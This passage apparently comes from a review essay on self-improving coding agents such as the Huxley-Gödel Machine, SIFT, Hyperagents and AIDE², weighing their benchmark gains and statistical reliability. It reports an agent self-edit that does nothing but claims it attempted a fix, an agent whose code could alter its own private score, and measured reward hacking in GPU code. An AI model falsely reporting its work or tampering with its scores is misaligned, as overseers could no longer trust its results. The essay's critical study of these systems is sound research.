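| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | stalled | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

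HGM's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is two tasks on each benchmark. (For Polyglot, this assumes a set of 59 tasks, which fits the percentages.) The paper reports no repeat runs, so luck could easily explain the lead. The agents also attempted these tasks during the search, so the scores are not held-out results.

The difference in processor time is much larger. HGM used 2.4 times fewer CPU hours on SWE-bench and 6.9 times fewer on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues expected this saving because HGM runs edits and tests in parallel, starting a new job as soon as a processor becomes free. The limit on task attempts was the same, so the saving doesn't mean that HGM needed fewer tests. Running tests in parallel also makes new agents look better than they are, because easy tasks finish first. Many agents solved their first ten tasks, but the effect had almost disappeared after 50.

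A larger run used all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 8,000 attempts. The starting agent had only a shell tool and could spend up to five hours on each task. The score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%, higher than that of any human-designed agent on the leaderboard using the same model, GPT-5 mini.

Wang and colleagues then tested the winner on SWE-bench Lite and compared it with SWE-agent, a scaffold built by people. Of the benchmark's 300 tasks, 93 also appear in SWE-bench Verified, so the team reported a separate score for the other 207.

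| Scaffold and model | All 300 tasks | 207 unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent, GPT-5 mini | 44.0% | 34.8% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 mini | 47.6% | 39.6% |
| HGM's agent, GPT-5 mini | 49.0% | 40.1% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.7% | 48.3% |
| HGM's agent, GPT-5 | 57.3% | 48.8% |

With GPT-5 mini, self-modification added 8.2 points on the tasks used in the search and 5.3 on the unseen tasks, so some of the gain transferred to new tasks. With GPT-5, HGM's agent matched SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, the best officially checked entry in September 2025. Wang and colleagues call this human-level design, but HGM led by a single unseen task in each comparison, and the two leading entries used different models. The paper doesn't give the starting agent's score with GPT-5, so we can't tell how much the improved scaffold contributed to the 57.3%.

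One of the self-edits that Wang and colleagues published adds a function meant to resolve errors automatically. The function repairs nothing and only records messages such as "Would attempt to install Python module", but it then reports that it attempted a fix.

### SIFT: judging agents by their code

Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, use a language model to read the code of new agents while slower tests are still running. Their system, SIFT, compares each new agent with up to ten of the strongest existing ones. By their figures, a comparison between two agents costs about 4 cents, while writing an edit costs about 12 cents and testing the new agent on 50 Polyglot tasks costs $6.

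The judge sees the source files of both agents and predicts which will perform better. It never sees the benchmark tasks or the results. SIFT combines its verdicts using the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each agent $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that the judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability

$$\frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}.$$

If one agent has strength 2 and another has strength 1, the judge should prefer the stronger one in two comparisons out of three. SIFT finds the strengths that best fit all the verdicts so far. It also adds a few imaginary wins and losses, because otherwise a new agent that had won every comparison could have infinite strength.

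The system then ranks the agents twice, once by strength and once by benchmark score. With the settings that Fu and colleagues used, the chance of choosing agent $i$ as a parent is

$$P(i) \propto \frac{e^{-r_b(i) - r_a(i)}}{1 + v_i},$$

where $r_b$ is its rank by strength, $r_a$ is its rank by score, and $v_i$ is the number of times it has already been a parent. Dropping one place in either ranking makes an agent about 2.7 times less likely to be chosen. The count $v_i$ includes failed edits, which the Darwin Gödel Machine's formula ignores. An agent whose tests haven't finished temporarily takes its parent's score, so SIFT can start editing a promising agent before its results arrive.

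With o3-mini doing the tasks, SIFT raised the score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 14.2% to 35.1%. Three repeat runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine had reached 30.7% after producing 80 agents, whereas SIFT was limited to 30 agents. The paper gives the cost of the SIFT run as $150 in the text and $87 in a table. A version without the judge scored 29.8%, so the judge may have added about 5 points. Most of the speed-up came from running edits and tests in parallel.

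With a Qwen model, SIFT scored 31.1% on Polyglot using 224 CPU hours, while HGM scored 30.5% using 347. Fu and colleagues count this as an improvement, but the scores aren't comparable because SIFT's comes from all 225 tasks and HGM's appears to come from only 59.

Retests are better evidence that the judge helps. Fu and colleagues ran a search on 50 tasks from TerminalBench, a benchmark of long command-line tasks, then tested selected agents three times on all 89 tasks.

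| Agent | Score during search | Average on the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 of 50 | 26.0 of 89 |
| Judge's top choice | 18 of 50 | 32.7 of 89 |
| Highest score, with judge | 19 of 50 | 25.0 of 89 |
| Highest score, without judge | 19 of 50 | 26.0 of 89 |

The two agents with the highest search scores were no better than the starting agent on the full benchmark, as expected from best-of-many bias. The judge's top choice did outperform the starting agent. The judge had also identified faults in the high-scoring agent from the same run. That agent's main new feature, a tool for checking its own solutions, was off by default, and its rewritten shell tool started a new session for every command although it was described as remembering earlier ones. SIFT's published algorithm would have returned this agent because it selects the one with the highest score.

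The judge's advantage was less clear on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Without the judge, the highest-scoring agent solved 51.7% during the search but averaged only 42.2% in three retests. The runner-up from the same search averaged 51.1%, slightly more than the judge's top choice at 49.4%. Each condition had only one search, so these results don't show how often the judge would help.

A judge that only reads code can miss problems that appear when the model and scaffold work together. It also tends to rank conservative changes higher, so SIFT could pass over unusual but useful ones. On Polyglot, the correlation between the judge's rankings and the ranking by score was 0.68 when it read complete files and about 0.40 when it read only lists of changes. The judge in the strongest runs was GPT-5.4, which is more capable than the models that did the tasks. SIFT therefore relies partly on outside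 expertise, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does when o1 chooses its improvements.

### The Mendel Gödel Machine: learning from several attempts

HGM and SIFT still base each edit on little evidence about what went wrong, even though the archive holds logs of many attempts. The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps HGM's method of choosing parents but gives them more of these logs to compare. *Mendel Gödel Machine* describes three kinds of edit, named after ideas from genetics:

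- In a clonal mutation, the agent studies one failed attempt, as in HGM.
- In a reaction-norm mutation, the agent compares its own attempts at two tasks and looks for a recurring weakness.
- In a cross-lineage hybridisation, the agent compares its failed attempt with another agent's attempt at the same task. It adapts what worked to its own code without copying the other agent's files.

Suppose an agent fails a task after reading a file badly and running the wrong test command. Its next edit could address either problem. If it then fails another task after running the wrong test command again, the comparison suggests fixing that first. Similarly, in the paper's mathematical model, each task requires several parts of the scaffold to work, so a single failure could have many causes. Comparing two failures with a shared cause narrows the search to the parts they have in common. If the failures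 have different causes, the comparison can mislead the agent.

The system needs attempts it can compare, so it favours test tasks that some agent has already failed. This makes agents from different branches more likely to attempt the same task.

Both systems used the same Qwen model, had 200 task attempts and produced 24 new agents. On SWE-bench Verified, the Mendel Gödel Machine gained 10 points and HGM gained 5. The difference was much larger on Polyglot, where the starting agent scored 50.8%, HGM reached 77.9% and the Mendel Gödel Machine reached 93.2%. The comparisons required no extra task attempts, and the two systems used a similar number of tokens per step on average.

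The ablations make the Polyglot result harder to interpret. The score was 79.7% without reaction-norm mutation and 74.6% without hybridisation, so removing either one brought the system back to about HGM's level. The two kinds of edit may work much better together, but the full system may also have had a lucky run. The authors acknowledge that the cost of the experiments limited how many independent runs they could report.

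The agents from the Polyglot searches also performed very differently on harder tasks. On a sample of SWE-bench Pro, which uses larger software projects, the starting agent solved 16.7% of the tasks, HGM's agent 13.3% and the Mendel Gödel Machine's agent 26.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, they solved 41.7%, 43.3% and 55.0% respectively. HGM's large gain on Polyglot therefore hardly transferred, although HGM's agent from the SWE-bench Verified search did transfer well to two DeepSeek models.

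The method helps little at the start of a search, when the archive contains few attempts to compare. It also relies on the model to work out from long logs why an attempt failed, and even with better evidence the model may make a poor edit.

### Scoring edits before they run

HGM has no information about a new agent until that agent attempts a task. Darzi and colleagues point out that HGM's draw for an untested agent averages 50% regardless of the edit that produced it. Their method instead predicts an edit's value from its text, so the system can write several edits and test only the most promising one.

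An embedding model, which represents text as a list of numbers, turns each edit into 1,536 numbers. A random projection reduces these to eight, $e_1$ to $e_8$. The predicted score of the new agent is

$$\hat{v} = w_0 R_{\text{par}} + w_1 e_1 + \cdots + w_8 e_8 + b,$$

where $R_{\text{par}}$ is the parent's score. To find the weights, each run first makes 96 trial edits and has each resulting agent attempt 16 tasks four times. The weights then stay fixed. At each of the 24 search steps, the system writes eight edits and tests the one with the highest predicted score.

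The main comparison used GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a set of short Python exercises. Over 12 runs, the chosen agents averaged 87.0% on held-out tasks. Agents chosen by an ablation that predicted scores from $R_{\text{par}}$ alone averaged 84.2%, and the starting agent averaged 81.2%. The 95% interval for the 2.8-point difference between the two predictors runs from 0.7 to 5.0 points, so the text of the edit probably carried useful information.

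The method's advantage over HGM's selection rule is less certain. That rule averaged 85.1%, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the averages were 86.6% and 86.5%. On Polyglot, the new method led by 2.7 points with GPT-4o and 1.2 with Claude. The comparison also left out one of HGM's strengths, because every new agent attempted all the search tasks, even if it failed the first few.

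The method avoids testing seven of every eight edits in the search, but it didn't reduce total testing in these experiments because Darzi and colleagues gave every method the same budget. On HumanEval+, the trial edits used 72% of that budget. The predictor would save more testing if one set of trial edits could be used for a longer search or several searches, but it might become less accurate as the scaffold changed. Its predictions were weak even for held-out trial edits, with correlations between predicted and actual rankings of only 0.18 to 0.34. A good edit unlike any of the trial edits could easily get a low score and never be tested.

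### Improvement without task tests

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, go further and use no benchmark results to guide the search. Their system, ELITE, produces each new generation in four steps:

1. A language model reads the agent's code and a short history of earlier changes, and proposes several improvements that each address a specific weakness.
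2. The system implements each improvement separately on a copy of the same parent. Automatic checks remove any copy that, for example, doesn't compile or lacks a required function.
3. The model reads the remaining versions and decides which changes work together, which overlap, and which conflict or are too complicated. It then writes a compatible selection into the parent's code as a single new edit.
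4. The new agent replaces the parent if it passes stricter checks, including a short trial of its tools and main workflow. Otherwise, the parent stays.

This lets ELITE keep useful parts of several new versions. Suppose one version adds line-range viewing and another adds a better test runner. HGM has to choose one as a parent and may rediscover the other feature later, whereas ELITE can include both in the next generation.

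On 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, ELITE raised the agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6%. HGM reached 88.3%, a lead of less than two tasks, but took 3.2 times as long as ELITE. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and took 8.8 times as long. ELITE didn't use task results to decide which changes to keep, so its score isn't inflated by picking the best of many candidates during the search.

Ren and colleagues show that ELITE still needs some testing, since performance collapsed when they removed the automatic checks. These checks establish that an agent runs, but they don't measure how well it solves tasks. For that, ELITE depends on the model's judgement of what makes a good coding agent, so it may miss weaknesses that appear only when the agent works on real tasks. If a new version runs correctly but solves fewer tasks than its parent, ELITE still builds the next generation on it.

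## Hyperagents: making the improvement procedure editable

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent writes its own edits, but a separate model with a fixed prompt decides what to change. *Hyperagents* describes a system from Meta, the University of British Columbia and other institutions that removes this fixed step. Each agent is a single Python program with two parts. The task agent solves the tasks, and the meta agent improves the program by editing any of its code, including the meta agent's own. The researchers call such a program a hyperagent and the whole system DGM-Hyperagents, or DGM-H. STOP's improver could already rewrite itself, but it was judged only on programs it wrote for computational problems. DGM-H also works on tasks such as reviewing papers.

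### Why the earlier design needed coding tasks

The Darwin Gödel Machine's tests and its self-edits are both programming tasks, so favouring agents with high test scores should also favour those that are good at improving themselves.

The overlap disappears if the task is to predict whether a conference will accept a paper. A new instruction in the agent's prompt to check whether the experiments support the main claim may make the agent a better reviewer, but it won't make the agent better at editing Python. To use the Darwin Gödel Machine here, a designer has to add a separate task agent for reviewing. The scores then measure only the reviewer, so the coding agent that makes the edits goes untested.

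DGM-H's scores also come from the task agent alone, so it doesn't restore the overlap. A better improver is credited only later, if its descendants score well. But the improver can now adapt to the task, for instance by changing how it analyzes past failures.

### How an edit changes later edits

The first hyperagent is very simple. Its task agent makes one call to a language model. Its improver has a shell, a file editor and a one-line instruction to modify any part of the codebase. The improver also receives the location of earlier test results and the number of rounds remaining. In each round, the chosen parent's improver edits a copy of the whole program.

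In one run, the improver gave itself a memory that stored conclusions as well as scores. In one note, it recorded that generation 55 had judged 63% of papers correctly but rejected too many, while generation 64 had scored 61% with a better balance, and it planned to combine the two. It later recorded that generation 66 had dropped to 52% and was accepting 94% of papers because the previous edit had over-corrected. It then wrote a new prompt with explicit grounds for rejection. Without the memory, each new improver would have had to work this out again from the raw results.

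*MetaShare* (2026) criticises how DGM-H passes on such lessons. The archive gives each agent one score, and an agent's notes about a failed change reach only its own descendants. Agents on other branches may therefore repeat the mistake.

### Scores on three kinds of task

The researchers ran each method five times and report the median and a 95% interval. With so few runs, the interval covers roughly the range from the worst run to the best.

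On Polyglot, DGM-H used the same models and number of rounds (80) as the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7% (23.1% to 28.0%), a gain of 18.3 points, compared with 16.5 for the earlier system.

A second experiment combined two tasks in each run of 100 rounds. One was to predict accept or reject decisions for machine-learning papers. The other was to write reward functions, the formulas that define what a simulated four-legged robot should learn. The table gives results on held-out tasks.

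| Version | Paper review, accuracy | Robot reward design, score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0% | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0% (0 to 51%) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 59% (57 to 65%) | 0.348 (0.305 to 0.385) |
| DGM-H, fixed improver | 0% (0 to 13%) | 0.213 (0.180 to 0.348) |
| DGM-H, no archive | 0% (0 to 56%) | 0.116 (0.0 to 0.348) |
| Full DGM-H | 71% (59 to 75%) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |
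| Baseline written by people | 63% | 0.348 |

The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* gives the same main figures but doesn't explain the initial 0% score in paper review. Random guessing would get about half of such decisions right if they were evenly split. The starting agent scored 0% because its answers weren't in the format that the scoring program required, so part of the rise to 71% came from learning that format. The lead over the 63% baseline is better evidence of reviewing skill, but it is much less certain because the interval includes 63%.

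The same problem affects the ablations. A median of 0% means that at least three of the five runs scored 0%, probably because they never fixed the format. The full system's worst run still appears to have beaten the best run of either ablation on both tasks, so an editable improver and an archive helped. But much of the difference in paper review may come from how reliably each version fixed the format.

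The robot experiment is a better test of general skill. During the search, agents wrote reward functions for walking forward. In the final test, they had to make the robot raise its body as high as possible. A reward based directly on height produces a robot that stands tall and stays there, which scores 0.348. Jumping scores higher, but the reward has to encourage the robot to crouch first. DGM-H's agents almost always got the robot to jump, while agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often left it standing.

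DGM-H's lead over the hand-adapted version was not statistically significant on either task, so the safest conclusion is that its editable improver did about as well as one that a person had customised.

### Moving an improver to a new field

A high score doesn't show whether the improver itself got better. To test this, the researchers moved improvers from the paper and robot runs to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They then froze each improver and let it produce 50 new task agents. Their measure is

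$$\text{imp@}k = U(A^*_k) - U(A),$$

where $A$ is the starting task agent, $A^*_k$ is the best of the $k$ agents that the improver produces, and $U$ is the share of test solutions to which an agent gives the same grade as a human expert. A separate set of solutions determines which agent counts as best, which avoids best-of-many bias.

The researchers took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs. Like the Huxley-Gödel Machine, they judged candidates by their descendants. For each agent $i$ with at least three descendants, they calculated

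$$G(i) = \frac{1}{|D(i)|}\sum_{j \in D(i)} (\alpha_j - \alpha_i)\, 0.6^{\,d(i,j)},$$

where $D(i)$ is the set of descendants, $\alpha$ is a score on the original tasks, and $d(i,j)$ is the number of generations between the two agents. A child that scores 10 points higher contributes 6 points to the sum, and an equally good grandchild contributes 3.6.

They also moved each half of the hyperagent separately, to find out which half mattered.

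| Moved from the earlier run | imp@50 in each of five runs, in points | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 1, 0, 0, 13 | 0 |
| Task agent only | 56, 10, 0, 0, 19 | 10 |
| Improver only | 66, 63, 57, 55, 62 | 62 |
| Both | 63, 63, 60, 54, 63 | 63 |

The evolved improvers gained at least 55 points in every run that began with the original task agent, while the original improver never gained more than 13 from the same starting point. The difference must therefore come from the improver. Improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained nothing when moved in the same way. This is the cleanest evidence so far that a system built on a language model improved its own improver, and that the improvement carried over to a different task.

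The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because the original improver was basic. Its instruction didn't mention scores, and the starting task agent again got 0% because its answers were unreadable. An improver that had learned to look through past results and fix faults like this would raise the score a lot right away. Starting from a task agent with readable answers would have shown how much else the evolved improvers had learned.

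A longer experiment suggests that the advantage was mostly a head start. The whole system, including the improver, could keep changing for 200 rounds. Runs that began with an evolved hyperagent reached 64% (55 to 72%), and runs that began with the original one reached 61% (51 to 68%), not a significant difference.

The researchers also had an evolved improver start from ProofAutoGrader, a good grader that people had written for this benchmark. Over 200 rounds, accuracy on the 100 test solutions rose from 67% to 70%. On the full benchmark, which includes solutions used in the search, it rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. They report no matching run with the original improver, so the result doesn't show whether the evolved one was better at this harder job.

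### What the system still could not edit

DGM-H's agents could change their prompts, tools, memory and control flow, but not the language model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds or the rule for choosing parents. The researchers kept these parts fixed for safety, to stop agents from tampering with their scores, and to keep runs comparable. The rule for choosing parents is like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, except that the midpoint of its S-shaped curve follows the average score of the three best agents.

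In a preliminary experiment, agents could also edit the parent-selection rule. Their rules did better than choosing parents at random but worse than the handwritten rule, The Decoder reports.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to mathematical optimisation, with a similar limit on what can be edited. One agent edits an optimisation program, and a second edits both the first agent's instructions and its own. Parent selection is again a fixed rule, modelled on the one in DGM-H.

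### An outside test on games

*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested hyperagents on six text-based games. An agent improved itself on one game, then played new rounds of that game, harder rounds and different games.

In a combat game, the agent's score rose from 0.60 to 1.43 on new rounds and from 0.23 to 1.31 on harder ones. Scores on new rounds rose in five of the six games. When Xu and colleagues moved agents to a different game that relies mainly on the same ability, such as planning or reasoning, scores rose in only two of six cases. They moved whole agents that had stopped changing, so their results don't contradict the mathematics test, in which the moved improver went on to write new task agents. The results do show that an agent from one of these searches may be no use on a neighbouring task without further editing.

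### AIDE²: keeping a rewrite only after a hidden test

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how to decide which rewrites to keep. Its system, AIDE², from the company Weco AI, has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on problems such as training a model to make accurate predictions. It sees a public score for each attempt, then submits one solution. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code.

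The system grades every rewritten agent $a$ by running it on $T$ tasks and averaging its private scores:

$$g(a) = \frac{r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_T}{T}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the score of the solution submitted for task $t$, measured on data that the research agent never sees. A rewrite replaces the current agent only if it gets a higher grade. All agents have the same dollar budget for a given task, so they can't get a higher grade by spending more, as some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents may have done.

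In eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 of a research agent that Weco AI's engineers had developed over two years. Two more runs accepted two and four rewrites. The hidden test affected which rewrites were accepted, since about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current agent on the public scores.

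The final grade is still the highest of many noisy ones, so Srikanth and colleagues also used four benchmarks that were not used in the search. The table shows means and standard errors.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (contest algorithms) | MLE-Bench (machine learning) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | FML-Bench (research code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
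| Accepted at step 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| Accepted at step 85 | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Built by engineers | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The final agent clearly improved on the starting agent. It also beat the engineers' agent by a wide margin on ALE-Bench, where the engineers' agent did no better than the starting agent. Its lead in forecasting is also large but much less certain, because it comes from three attempts at a single task and the results of the engineers' agent varied widely. The final agent and the engineers' agent are level on FML-Bench and about one standard error apart on MLE-Bench.

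Two of the main changes were a search that alternates between five strategies and a short summary that replaces the full history of attempts. By the end of a run, the summary made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks, leaving more of the budget for new attempts. Another change, a rule meant to avoid choosing solutions that scored well by luck, never affected which solution the agent submitted.

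The final agent also contained a patch for a faulty private scoring script, which had marked every test case as failed whenever one crashed. The repair was legitimate, but it means the agent's code could affect its own private score.

On a separate set of tasks, the agents wrote code to speed up calculations on graphics chips. Srikanth and colleagues counted a result as reward hacking if the code was faster in an isolated test but crashed or lost more than half of its speed-up in real use. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. The final agent and the engineers' agent differed by only three cases out of 38. The measure also can't distinguish deliberate cheating from code that didn't work well elsewhere.

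The improver stayed fixed throughout the eight-day run, although Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement. The engineers' agent proposed every rewrite, so the setup was closer to ADAS than to a hyperagent. Srikanth and colleagues tested an evolved improver separately, by having the agent from step 47 run the outer loop. They compared it with the engineers' agent, a much stronger baseline than the one-line improver in the mathematics test. Each agent led three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The final grades averaged 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The evolved agent got close to its final level in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the engineers' agent, but the runs varied too much to show that it was faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say that enough runs to settle the question would be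 prohibitively expensive.

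## How large the gains were and whether they compounded

Published searches with self-modifying coding agents report gains of roughly 5 to 36 points. The table lists the main ones. "Partly" held out means the search used some of the tasks that count toward the final score. The last column gives the cost in dollars where possible, and otherwise processor time or the size of the search.

| Search and benchmark | Start | Final | Tasks | Held out? | Runs | Model doing the tasks | Cost or size of a run |
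|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA, SWE-bench Verified | 17% | 53% | 50 | No | 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini | $7,000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% | 200 | No | 1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $22,000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% | 225 | Partly | 3 | o3-mini | Up to $400 for tests |
| Hyperagents, Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% | 225 | Partly | 5 | o3-mini | 80 rounds |
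| SIFT, Polyglot | 14.2% | 35.1% | 225 | Partly | 4 | o3-mini | $87 to $150 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, SWE-bench Verified | 40.0% | 56.7% | 60 | No | 1 | GPT-5 mini | 517 CPU hours |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, larger run | 53.2% | 61.4% | 500 | No | 1 | GPT-5 mini | 8,000 task attempts |
| The same agent, SWE-bench Lite | 34.8% | 40.1% | 207 | Yes | 1 | GPT-5 mini | – |

(The $400 is an upper estimate, based on 80 agents at $5 for 60 tasks each.)

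The rows can't be ranked against each other because the models, tasks and budgets differ. Still, the two largest gains came from the two agents that started out weakest on SWE-bench, and the smallest gain is the only one measured entirely on held-out tasks. Darzi and colleagues measured similarly modest held-out gains of 4 to 8 points.

### Weak starting agents

Zhang and colleagues gave the Darwin Gödel Machine a simple starting agent so that any improvement would be easy to see. This makes sense for a demonstration, but it also makes the gain larger. The human-built OpenHands scaffold solved 51.0% of the same tasks with the same model, so the search closed 30 of the 31 points between its starting agent and a good human design. SICA also ended about level with OpenHands, so neither search produced a better agent than programmers could already download in April 2025.

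The Huxley-Gödel Machine's larger run started with a better agent, but its final agent solved only one more of the unseen SWE-bench Lite tasks than the human-built SWE-agent.

The choice of scaffold can account for differences this large. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists scores on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks for several models, each in two human-built scaffolds. GPT-5 solved 46% in SWE-agent and 12% in a general-purpose scaffold. On its low reasoning setting, o4-mini solved 54% and 6% in the same two scaffolds. A search that started from the general-purpose scaffold could gain 40 points just by rediscovering ordinary coding tools.

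Polyglot is an exception. The Darwin Gödel Machine started below Aider on that benchmark and ended well above it, though extra attempts at each task may explain part of the gain.

Matching a good human design without a human designer is a real result, and it may be cheaper than paying engineers. But it's weak evidence that a search would keep improving agents past that level, partly because the models may have seen open-source scaffolds in training. Newer models have also had trouble exceeding it. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), models had to develop agents on their own, and none fully surpassed the baseline on SWE-bench.

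### The best of 80 equal agents

Suppose a search produces 80 agents that all truly solve 40% of tasks, and tests each one on its own random set of 60. No agent is better than any other, but some will be lucky. With $N$ agents, a true success rate of $p$ and $n$ tasks each, the top score will be about

$$p + m_N\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $m_N$ is the average value of the highest of $N$ random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 80 agents, $m_N$ is about 2.43. The standard error of each score is 6.3 points, so the expected top score is $40 + 2.43 \times 6.3$, or about 55%. The luckiest agent solves 33 tasks instead of 24. With ten agents the top score would be near 50%, and with a thousand it would be near 60%.

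Luck can also look like steady progress. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) calculates what happens when a greedy loop tests proposals that are all exactly as good as the starting agent. The loop accepts any proposal that beats the current best score. Out of 99 such proposals, it accepts 4.2 on average, and the curve of best scores rises each time. AIDE² accepted seven of 99 rewrites, which is not enough above that average to be convincing. The agent's results on four benchmarks outside the search are much better evidence that it improved.

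The Darwin Gödel Machine's staged testing reduces this bias. The lucky agent in the example solved 33 of the first 60 tasks, so it would qualify for the full 200. At its true success rate of 40%, it would solve about 56 of the 140 new tasks. Its total would be about 89 of 200, or 44.5%, so the overestimate would shrink from 15 points to 4.5. Some bias remains because the first 60 results still count and the search may pick the best of several 200-task scores.

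The example also exaggerates the problem because real searches usually give every agent the same tasks, so an easy set raises all the scores together. Equally good agents then differ only by the variation between repeated attempts. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* estimates this variation at 2.3 points per test for the Darwin Gödel Machine. With that figure, the best of 80 equally good agents would score about 46%, not 55%. However, agents can still fit the shared tasks in ways that don't carry over to other tasks, and staged testing only partly protects against this.

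In practice, the overestimate was about 10 points both for the Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot and for one of SIFT's high scorers on SWE-bench Verified. SICA used no staging, and if its 16 versions had all been equally good, the best score on separate sets of 50 tasks would have been about 12 points too high. Subtracting 12 points would still leave SICA with a gain of more than 20. Luck could therefore explain only part of the biggest gains, but it could explain most of a gain of 5 or 10 points on 60 tasks.

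### How much to credit to self-reference

With a fixed improver, the Darwin Gödel Machine's score still rose 19 points, from 20.0% to 39.0%. The full system gained 30 points, so self-reference might account for the other 11. On the Polyglot search tasks, the gain was 14 points with a fixed improver, and self-reference might account for another 10.

The 11 points can't be treated as self-editing's separate share of the total gain. Switching to greedy selection also lowered the score by 10 points, and removing the archive lowered it by 27. With the 11 points for self-editing, the losses add up to 48 points, much more than the whole gain, so the parts evidently depend on one another. For example, the greedy version could still edit its own improver, but it did no better than the version with a fixed improver.

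One source of uncertainty in the 11-point gap is chance variation in the two winning agents' test scores. If both agents attempted all 200 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the gap is just over two standard errors. If the fixed-improver agent attempted only 60, the standard error is about 7 points and the gap is much less convincing.

The other kind is luck in the search itself. A second run would draw different parents and different failures, and might find the string-replacement tool late or not at all. Zhang and colleagues ran each version once on SWE-bench, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between runs. Counting only this source, the 11-point difference would be at least two standard errors if final scores for the same version had a standard deviation of about 4 points or less.

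Three Polyglot runs of the full Darwin Gödel Machine had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but the variation can be much larger. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge*, GPT-5.4 developed three agents that scored 16.8%, 50.0% and 6.8% on SWE-bench. The Darwin Gödel Machine probably varies less, because editing an agent step by step leaves less room for things to go wrong than developing a whole one. Still, a standard deviation of 4 points or more would not be surprising.

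The gap is a reason to think that self-editing helped, especially since the Polyglot result supports the same conclusion. But it doesn't show how much self-editing helped, and the full run's larger testing budget may account for part of the gap.

Comparisons based on single runs are still common. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), which describes a system that improves agents and their evaluators together, compares one run of each method in each field. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies of self-described recursive self-improvement. Only 22% repeated the whole loop at least twice and tested the results outside it, while 60% tested the final system on tasks not used for selection. An AI assistant did much of the initial classification and made a fair number of errors, but a random sample classified by a person gave even lower figures, 14% and 45%.

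### Whether failures steer the edits

An edit in the Darwin Gödel Machine usually starts from a task that the agent failed. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, an October 2026 preprint by Rong He, uses the logs that Zhang and colleagues released to test whether the system improves by learning from these failures.

The test relies on the system picking the failed task at random. Suppose an agent failed 40 tasks, and its edited child solves four of them. If the choice of task had no influence on the edit, the chosen task has a 10% chance of being among the four. If it influenced the edit, the chosen task should be among them more often.

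Of 145 edits, 12 repaired the chosen task, compared with 16.4 expected by chance alone. The new agents solved 8.3% of the chosen tasks and 11.6% of their parents' other failures, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +2.0 points. Rong He calculated that the test would very probably have detected an effect of 10 points, which would have nearly doubled the repair rate. The test could have missed a smaller effect.

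This result is evidence against the idea that the system works by diagnosing and repairing particular failures, but the feedback may still have been useful. The proposals are meant to be general, and the agent that writes the code never sees the failed task. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures from two projects led to the same proposal, to let the agent edit a range of lines. A better file tool helps with many tasks, so it needn't help the task that prompted it more than the others.

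The average edit changed scores very little. On SWE-bench, a typical edit in the full system repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. Edits raised scores by 1.1 points on average in the full system and lowered them by 0.7 points when the improver was held fixed. Some edits were based on a general goal written by the system's designers, such as avoiding empty patches, instead of a failed task. Across the three SWE-bench runs, these edits raised scores by 0.34 points on average, and edits based on o1's diagnoses raised them by 0.33.

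Rong He simulated the searches to see whether such edits could still produce the published gains. The simulated edits were as likely to hurt as to help, but their effects varied as much as those of the real edits appeared to. He selected the parent agents using the Darwin Gödel Machine's own rules.

| Version | Median top score in simulation | Middle 90% of simulated runs | Actual top score |
|---|---|---|---|
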